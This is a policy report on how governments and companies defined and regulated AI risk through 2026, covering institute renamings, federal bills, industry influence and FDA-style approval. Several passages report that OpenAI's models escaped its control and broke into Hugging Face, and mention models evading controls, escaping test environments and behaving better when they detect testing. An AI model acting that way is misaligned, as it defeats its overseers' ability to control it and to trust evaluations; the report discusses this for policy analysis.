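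The center still publishes some guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The document describes ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures.

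That threshold is much lower than the one in California's SB 53, because nobody has to be hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly meet it. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information with the public. But they are voluntary, so a company that kept such an incident secret would not break any rule by ignoring them.

On November 24 the center also released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its users. It announced the guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A researcher might set two groups of students the same laboratory task, let only one group use a chatbot, and compare the results. An agreed method would help regulators decide whether a model gives the "expert-level" help with weapons that SB 53 describes.

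Reports on named models give people outside the companies the results of testing, which guidance on how to test does not. As of late November, the latest such report on CAISI's page was about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The center had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. These reports are useful to American buyers, but publishing the faults of a rival country's products takes little independence. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 were a better test of independence because they concerned leading American companies.

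CAISSI cannot penalize anyone, so it contributes to accountability mainly by producing evidence that Congress, customers and courts can use. If only the White House sees its findings, only the White House can question a company about them. Secrecy may also hurt the center in the long run. Carpenter attributes the FDA's influence to its reputation among doctors and scientists, and outsiders can't judge the quality of tests they never see.

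### Why governments dropped the word

Birtwistle and other critics think the renamings narrowed the institutes' remit. They are right about bias in Britain, which Kyle excluded in writing. They have a weaker case on loss of control, which Kyle mentioned to Parliament and which both institutes have kept working on. The narrowing is harder to measure in the United States because the original institute never listed the harms it covered. Still, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm could count among the "risks of advanced AI" but does not fit easily under national security.

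Kyle said the new name described work the institute was already doing. The British test results from 2024 mostly support this, but the institute's founding remit does not. Of the renamings, the change from CAISI to CAISSI comes closest to a change of name alone.

Officials may also have wanted to protect the work from political attack. By early 2025 many Republicans associated "AI safety" with Biden, censorship and diversity policies. The British institute depended on American companies for access to their models, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the US government. The two subjects that Kyle ruled out, bias and free speech, were also among Vance's complaints, and Kyle ruled them out three days after Vance's speech.

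The timing suggests that the new name was meant to protect the institute, but Kyle did not give this reason, and a government may plan such a change for months. The institute's continued work on alignment fits both this explanation and Kyle's claim that little had changed. If protection was the aim, renaming worked better in Britain than in the United States, where the center survived the change of government but lost two directors in a few months despite its new names.

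### What "safety" means to military engineers

Khlaaf and West think the word "safety" had lost its meaning well before governments dropped it. Engineers who build weapons and power plants use it to mean preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings. They assess a system's safety for a particular use and against a numerical target. On one common scale, for example, an emergency shutdown system at the lowest level may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than once in 10,000.

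According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers replaced this with the questions of whether a model shares human goals and whether it has dangerous abilities. They call the substitution "safety revisionism". It made safety sound speculative, so Vance could dismiss it as hand-wringing while calling for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering.

Khlaaf and West fear that armed forces will buy AI systems on the strength of the wrong tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for a particular use, not "vehicles" in general. Yet a US Defense Department task force on generative AI relied on general tests of what models can do, and Khlaaf and West say that Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar approach. They also warn against putting security ahead of safety, since the two affect each other. A commercial model inside a targeting system gives an enemy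 new ways to tamper with it, which could cause soldiers to attack the wrong people.

The argument about testing is strong, because a model that refuses to explain nerve agents may still misread satellite images, and a commander needs to know how often. The argument about Vance is weaker, because his main objection was to regulation, and he might have made the same speech even if AI developers had used every engineering term correctly. General tests are also useful, because a government can't learn from the failure rate of one military application whether a model could help a terrorist.

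Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, applied the argument to the British renaming in a separate statement. The renamed institute had announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that it would investigate the risks of military AI. But Khlaaf also warned against "superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems "under the banner of security" before they were ready, and called for evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

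Kyle had told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with AI companies. British law did not oblige those companies to hand over unreleased models, so an institute that did not work closely with them might have been unable to test models before their release. A legal right to inspect models would remove the dependence on the companies' cooperation, but neither renaming came with one.

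## Who would define AI risk in US federal law, 2026

No federal statute specifies how dangerous an AI model must be before the government can stop its release. In 2026 President Trump assigned part of that question to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. Anthropic wrote its own answer and circulated it on Capitol Hill, and members of Congress proposed at least five others.

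### A classified test for hacking

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a small group of national security officials designs classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before it is given to "trusted partners". These companies run critical infrastructure and get the most advanced models early, presumably so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

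The White House finished the framework for these tests in early August, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details. The White House invited AI companies to discuss the framework the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that developers do not have to take part. The term "covered model" still had no public definition when the Federation of American Scientists published its analysis on October 9.

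The framework uses a very narrow version of the security meaning of AI safety. It tests models only for hacking ability, so a model could help someone make a nerve agent, or encourage a teenager to self-harm, without becoming a covered model. The NSA's director sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes.

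President Biden's 2023 order published its definition of a dangerous model and required companies to report their test results, whereas Trump's order keeps the definition secret and makes participation voluntary.

Because the criteria are secret, a developer cannot work out before training a model whether the government will want to examine it. Under California's law, it can do so by estimating how much computing the training will use. If a new model goes on sale and the government says nothing, a customer such as a hospital cannot tell whether the model scored below the threshold or its developer never submitted it. Officials could also raise the threshold to avoid delaying a favoured company, and few people would know. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA in private, which provides some accountability, but customers and courts would have no information to act on.

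The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. Published tests might give hackers ideas, and developers could train their models to get misleading scores. But the government could still describe the level of ability that triggers a review, for example by saying that a model will be reviewed if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise. Research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards, and the agencies would keep the final say. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, although their assessments would take extra time. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

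The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Currently, a water company that the government excludes cannot know why or what it would have to change to qualify.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the text.

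Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

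The numbers in Anthropic's draft come from state law. California uses them to determine which risks a developer must plan for, but the draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. The word "imminent" limits intervention further.

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide a biology student through making a deadly virus. Many deaths are foreseeable, but if nobody is known to be planning an attack, the developer's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent. By the time the police discovered a plot, the model might have millions of users. If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody could recall it. A judge might read "imminent" more broadly, but the Commerce Department would have to act without being sure of that.

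The attack on Hugging Face shows the same difficulty. OpenAI's models escaped its control, which is one of the listed causes, but they caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To block similar models, the department would have to persuade a judge that a much worse attack was about to happen.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the draft's contents as "sensible policies". The spokesperson said the draft put into legal form a framework that the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. There is also a reasonable case for involving a judge, since an official who could block models alone might do so because the president disliked a company or its chatbot's political opinions. Trump's order on "woke AI" suggests that this worry is plausible.

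AI safety campaigners nevertheless reacted angrily. According to Stanciuc, Shakeel Hashim argued in *Transformer* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, because it would make models much harder to block and set no standards for the evaluators who would check them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Gold (2026) observes in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the episode put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive.

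The blocking power would be hard to use, as its critics say, but it would be new, because no statute now explicitly lets the Commerce Department keep a dangerous model off the American market. Whether the draft would improve on current law depends mostly on how much state law it would remove.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covers catastrophic risk. Its main requirements are risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

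The bill's text, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), counts security and evaluation costs, as well as training costs, as part of a developer's AI spending. If officials use that figure to measure a company's size, it could not make itself look smaller by relabelling training costs as safety work.

The July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary also from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). This official would write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, receive incident reports and license the organizations that check developers' work. Congress would therefore let an official set part of the threshold, as it did for food additives.

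The reporting rule in the summary is broader than California's. Developers would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, and the summary doesn't mention injury as a condition. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control. Developers would have to report deception by a model on much the same terms as in California.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, although it would let the government block dangerous models. The same article describes two stricter proposals. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers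 liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given that a developer may release several models a year.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would then test the models continuously. The risks would include loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments", a phrase that would fit the summer's break-ins. Developers would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

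Cantwell's framework also covers children's use of AI and its use in "consequential decisions", so it comes closer than the other proposals to the broad definition Kamala Harris proposed in 2023. But the framework has no legislative text. A committee aide said the penalties might be civil or criminal and that lawmakers would work them out later.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026) objects that the bill would apply to systems people already use.

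Definitions matter even more in a ban than in the other bills, because a system that meets the definition is illegal however safely its developer runs it. The list of traits lets the ban apply before a superintelligent machine exists, but a broad trait such as the ability to plan could cover ordinary software. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban targets a more specific danger, but Congress would still have to decide whether it covers a model that writes code for its successor while engineers check the work.

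| | Harms covered | Threshold | Burden of proof | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattacks | Classified | None on the developer, which may decline to take part | Director of the NSA |
| Anthropic's draft | Bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department, before it can block a model | A federal court |
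| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Partly left to rules in the July version; no binding safety standards in the revised one | Developer must assess its models and undergo audits | A new Commerce Department official |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers from advanced models | Government approval | Developer, before release | A new Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Dangers from advanced models; unintended harm to third parties | May include limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators gather evidence inside the company | A new Commerce Department regulator; courts for liability |
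| Cantwell's framework | Catastrophic risk, with separate provisions on children and consequential decisions | For NIST to set | Developer, through continuous testing and audits | NIST for standards; enforcement undecided |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The existence of superintelligent AI | Any listed "precursor" trait | Nobody has to show that a particular system is harmful | Congress, with a new department |

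Anthropic's draft and the MONITOR Act differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model whose dangers nobody fully understood, because the Commerce Department would probably lose in court if it tried to block the release. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait.

### Who would check the developers

Most of these proposals rely on evaluators from outside the company. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to notify it of any imminent risk. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would not need a licence and could certify themselves.

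Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. As with the auditors in Illinois, a ban on paying for a particular result would not prevent this competition.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, sees competition as an advantage. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argued that any fixed set of rules would soon be outdated, and that a market of independent verifiers could keep up if the verifiers were "accountable for real-world outcomes". But accountability for outcomes is a weak check on rare disasters. An evaluator could approve careless developers for ten years without a catastrophe, and its record would look as good as a strict competitor's. Licences, which the July bill required, would let officials remove a lax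 evaluator before anything went wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the government should do the checks itself at first because a market for independent checks does not exist yet. The government could gradually hand over the work to approved private evaluators, but would keep the power to act if they failed.

The government may not be ready either. Its testing centre at NIST has a small budget, and a more basic problem is that the evaluation methods are unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Congress can order an audit, but until evaluators agree on how to measure the risk, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about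 the same model.

### What would happen to state laws

A federal law can override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. If Congress defined AI risk with a high threshold and left state laws alone, a state could still set a lower one, but if Congress preempted those laws, the federal threshold would apply everywhere.

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. These requirements make up most of the laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. After the backlash, Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

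Obernolte and Trahan have moved away from preemption. Their first version, from June, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed the preemption. Transformer reports that Trahan's revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Cantwell's framework leaves preemption for a future bill. The Sanders and Casar ban would make state safety rules largely irrelevant for the systems it outlawed, because nobody could legally build them.

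Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responds to Cantwell in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He argues that a federal AI law must preempt state laws because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has also called for a federal standard to address the patchwork.

State laws on catastrophic risk are less confusing than this suggests, because the three states already share one definition of catastrophe. A developer could comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The objection would be stronger if many more states wrote their own definitions. Even then, Congress could adopt one national definition and still let states require more audits or faster reports.

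### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by December 4, a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

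The election changes who can write the definition. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, so the role her framework gives NIST could become the starting point for a Senate bill. Casar has said that banning AI that improves itself is a priority for the new Congress. But Trump can veto any bill, and Roll Call contrasts Cantwell's plan with the voluntary standards that the White House and some Republicans prefer. Until Congress passes a bill, the only federal definition of a dangerous model will be the NSA's, which is secret.

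### Evidence that companies influence definitions

Anthropic's draft is unusual because it contains a company's preferred definition in the company's own words. Researchers usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals. The last of these is close to a dispute about definitions, since a law that focuses on bioweapons may leave out discrimination.

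The experts described several ways companies exert influence. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine described companies managing the information that policymakers receive. Seven thought officials deferred to people in the industry because of their status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

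These counts show how many experts brought up each channel, not how much it changed any law. Seventeen people are too few to represent everyone in AI policy, and experts who worry about capture may be more willing to discuss it, so the study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They finished collecting documents in July 2025 and analysed 75. About half were updates on policies and safety measures, and most of the others were opinion pieces. The researchers labelled passages by subject, then examined how the companies used language to present themselves as authorities.

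The study found that the companies wrote a lot about responsibility but little about accountability, a term it takes from Bovens. The companies spread responsibility among themselves, governments and users. Google, for instance, has rules about how people may use its models. The documents rarely made clear who would face consequences if somebody was hurt.

The companies also welcomed regulation on certain conditions. Anthropic wanted rules to be as "surgical" as possible. Google warned governments that changing liability law might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety", and wanted thorough research to show that existing law had failed before anyone changed it. That would put the burden of proof on people who want a new liability rule, much as Anthropic's draft bill puts it on officials who want to block a model.

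The three companies also compared AI with dangerous industries that have long safety records. Anthropic cited the monitoring of nuclear power and the flight testing of aircraft to argue that AI needs evaluations too. The comparison supports testing AI but leaves open who should set the standard, a role that regulators have for aircraft.

The study's method depends on interpretation, and a reader who trusts the companies could see the same passages as sensible caution. The study also covers only three companies and the documents that a search engine ranked highest, and public statements may differ from what lobbyists say in private. Most importantly, neither study can show that a company caused a legislature to adopt a particular definition. To show this, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts of a bill with the changes companies asked for, and rule out that lawmakers had reached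 the same view independently.

### What companies know and what they want

Lawmakers still need the companies' help because developers know what their models did in unpublished tests, which safeguards failed and how long an evaluation takes. A legislature that ignored them might require a test that nobody can perform. But developers don't always know what their models are doing. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

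Developers' expertise also applies to some parts of a safety standard more than others. A developer can help determine whether a model could guide a novice through making a virus. It has no special knowledge about whether the government should have to wait for an imminent threat to 50 people before acting, because that depends on how much danger the public will accept in return for faster progress. The developer also has a lot of money at stake in that decision, since it can lose customers if a release is delayed.

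Those interests do not always lead companies to favour weak rules. OpenAI asked California to tighten its reporting law after the break-ins, and a large company may favour strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. So lawmakers cannot assume that the safest definition is the opposite of whatever a company proposes. They can ask companies for evidence about what models can do, have it checked by someone the companies do not pay, and set the threshold themselves.

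They could also disclose which companies supplied wording for a bill. The public learned about Anthropic's draft through a leak, and the company promised to revise it within four days. If a member of Congress had introduced the same text without naming its author, critics could have found the same faults, but they would not have known that the definition of danger was Anthropic's.

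## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved, 2023 to 2026

The MONITOR Act would make AI developers wait for government approval, as drug companies do. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and computer scientists, AI companies, senators and, briefly, the White House have since taken up the comparison. The FDA licenses products, oversees trials, approves labels, monitors side effects and presses companies to withdraw dangerous drugs. Most proposals copy only some of these functions, and they do not all copy the same ones.

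### The proposals since 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass set tests, such as one for whether it could copy itself, and independent experts would check the results. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reproduces his proposal.

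The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside Sam Altman, wanted "a safety review like we use [at] the FDA", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. Marcus also wanted an agency to monitor systems in use and recall flawed ones. He told TechCrunch that a company should run a trial before widespread deployment, and that Meta had been "a little bit careless" in letting its LLaMA model out.

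In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. The body could also audit applicants, according to Crowell & Moring. Licensing a company is weaker than FDA approval, because a drug company needs approval for every new drug, however good its record.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one of the most detailed plans. A company would need permission to train a model above a high computing threshold. It would first have to estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show how it would prevent theft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get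 a "deployment card" stating how the company could legally use it, much like a drug's label.

The Trump administration considered something similar in the spring of 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said an order might let companies release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", Fortune (2026) reported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) questioned whether any law gave the president the power to require this. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that Trump called off a signing ceremony on May 21 because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. The order he signed on June 2 created the voluntary hacking tests instead. That order states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business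 and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

By then OpenAI had moved away from Altman's 2023 position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's new federal framework could not block a release. Anthropic answered eight days later with a plan modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which an aircraft maker has to satisfy before it can sell a plane. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker, since officials would have had to prove an imminent danger in court.

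The best-known advocate in late 2026 is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. In a podcast on October 6, he argued that AI companies should have to convince a regulator before releasing a model, as drug companies convince the FDA at a cost of about a billion dollars. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), an account on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model because its own tests raised doubts about whether the model respected users' limits. Shelving the model may have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company could have required it.

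### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's "conceptual power", and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. By this definition, New York's registration rule is not approval regulation, because a developer can register without testing anything. A law that required tests but let the company release the model regardless of the results would not qualify either.

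*Certified Safe* lists several features of frontier AI that suit approval. Companies know far more about their models than the public does, and only a few companies can afford to train the largest ones. They all develop these models in much the same stages, so a regulator would know when to step in. Carpenter's earlier work suggests that approval can also enlarge a market by giving customers confidence that a regulator has kept the worst products out.

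But Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a known substance at a known dose. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to the internet or change its instructions, and it is unclear which of these changes creates a new product.
- Nobody can put reliable odds on some of the harms. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk. A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate how often a model will escape human control.
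- The harms may spread. A trial volunteer accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the victims of a cyberattack by a model have agreed to nothing.
- Responsibility is divided. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to a hospital, so no single applicant can answer for the finished product.

The second problem is probably the most serious. If the tests cannot detect a danger, approval may do harm by persuading customers that the danger does not exist, as Congress feared with tobacco. Unlike a drug, a capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

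Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could remove some of these obstacles. Congress also strengthened the FDA in stages, but it took the main steps only after disasters, which is the difficulty with waiting. Hinton guessed in October that things could be much worse within a year or two.

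### AI Now's lessons from the FDA

The AI Now Institute gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needs an FDA. Many of them answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute's report recommends copying specific FDA powers at certain points in the AI supply chain. FDA methods work best on a finished application, such as a tool for reading X-rays, because someone can test whether it does its job. They work much less well on the general-purpose model underneath, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. For those models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. It would still require developers to document their models and training data, because companies building applications need that information to get their own products approved.

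The institute's most original criticism is that AI policy neglects benefits. A regulator needs evidence of what a product achieves to decide whether its harms are worth accepting, but developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. Red-teaming does not provide this evidence because it only looks for failures.

AI Now also values the FDA because its approval process produces knowledge about drugs. The law scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to study them to get approval. AI developers might likewise study their models more thoroughly if they needed approval to sell them.

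An AI regulator modelled on the FDA would share two of its weaknesses. The FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale, and it depends partly on the industry it regulates. An AI regulator might depend on industry even more, because testing large models takes a great deal of computing power, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI themselves. Funding is another obstacle. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, about 700 times that of the government's AI testing centre, although the FDA covers far more products.

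Patients also have protection after a drug is approved, because a doctor can refuse to prescribe it and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. Most chatbot users have no such intermediary. The person harmed by an AI system may not be the one who chose it, as when an employer uses software to reject job applicants.

### What a trial would measure

A drug trial needs an endpoint, an outcome that the company and the FDA agree will count as success or failure. If that outcome would take years to appear, they may use a surrogate endpoint that predicts it, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. Choosing an endpoint turns a general word like "safe" into something testers can measure, and each meaning of AI safety would need a different endpoint.

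| Meaning of safety | Endpoint | Possible surrogate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-harm | Injuries among users, compared with similar people who do not use the system | Harmful replies in simulated conversations | Serious injuries are rare, so a trial needs many people |
| Content | Share of answers that break a written rule | None needed | Somebody has to write the rule |
| Catastrophic-risk | Mass deaths or loss of human control | Novices' success at a harmless laboratory task; attempts by the model to evade controls | Nobody can check the surrogate against the real outcome |
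| Security | Crimes and attacks that succeed with the model's help | Break-ins to a test network | Criminals change their methods after the trial |

The content endpoint is the easiest to measure, which may be one reason China could set a pass rate of 90 percent. The catastrophic endpoint is the hardest. Doctors can learn whether tumour shrinkage is a good surrogate for survival by checking whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. But a regulator who used laboratory tasks to predict a biological attack might never learn that the test was too easy or too hard unless an attack happened.

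### Two approval files for one model

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that teaches algebra to pupils aged 11 to 14. Its file can look much like one for a drug because it covers a stated use and a stated population. To show a benefit, the company could randomly assign 200 classes to use either the chatbot or ordinary homework for a term, then test every pupil without the chatbot. In the same podcast, Hinton warned that students who depend on AI for answers may lose the ability to reason for themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Testing pupils without the chatbot matters because their homework marks would not reveal such a loss.

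The file would also need evidence about harm. Wrong answers are common enough to count during the trial, but dangerous replies to distressed pupils should be very rare. If a tester sees no failures in n independent test conversations, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. So to show that the chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations with distressed pupils, the company would need about 300,000 such conversations without a failure. It would have to simulate nearly all of them, and the regulator would have to judge whether the simulated pupils behaved like real ones.

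If the regulator approved the chatbot, the label might limit it to algebra lessons under a school's supervision and warn against using it for counselling. The regulator could accept some wrong answers if pupils learned more overall.

Suppose a second official has to judge whether the same model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The stated use and the age of the pupils no longer matter, because the dangerous user is anyone who can get access and is willing to lie. A label saying "not for making viruses" would not deter a terrorist. This use has no benefit, so the official can weigh the risk only against the model's value for other purposes.

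This file would need at least three kinds of evidence. The first is an uplift trial, in which biology students attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills. The company should remove the model's refusals for this trial, since an attacker might get around them. Second, specialists would try to break the refusals, to see how much protection they add. Third, the company would have to show that nobody could steal the model, which hardly matters for the algebra file.

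Even a good trial result might not be reassuring. If 60 students used the model and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 5 percent. At that rate, almost 50 of 1,000 people seriously trying to build a weapon could master the step the trial imitated. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate, but recruiting volunteers for weeks of laboratory work is expensive, and they may be less determined than a terrorist.

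The two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same model. It might be sensible to approve the tutor on condition that the company builds it on a model that knows less biology, since algebra pupils would lose nothing. That option would be available only if someone examined both files together.

### Delay and the cost of approval

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting in September that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) reports the argument that medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies introduce new models every two months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that delaying a model could hold back progress across the economy, whereas delaying a drug mainly affects patients with one disease.

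The FDA's record with medical AI gives this objection some support. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review that found 97 percent of AI devices for eye care available in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States. A chest X-ray tool that can identify 124 findings abroad may look for only five in American hospitals. These figures are evidence of slower access, but whether American patients are worse off depends on how well the missing tools work. Slower approval also kept thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe, off the American market.

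A review need not take years. Trump's order asks developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of access. A regulator could also exempt minor updates and concentrate on models that are much more capable than their predecessors. But some evidence would still arrive too late. A developer on Sacks's schedule would have replaced a model before a term-long classroom trial of it produced results.

Approval could favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay. AI Now, which supports stronger regulation, concedes that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition. Requiring approval only above a high computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, since training one of the most capable models already cost over $100 million in 2024. But a university laboratory that adapted an approved frontier model would still need approval if each adaptation required its own.

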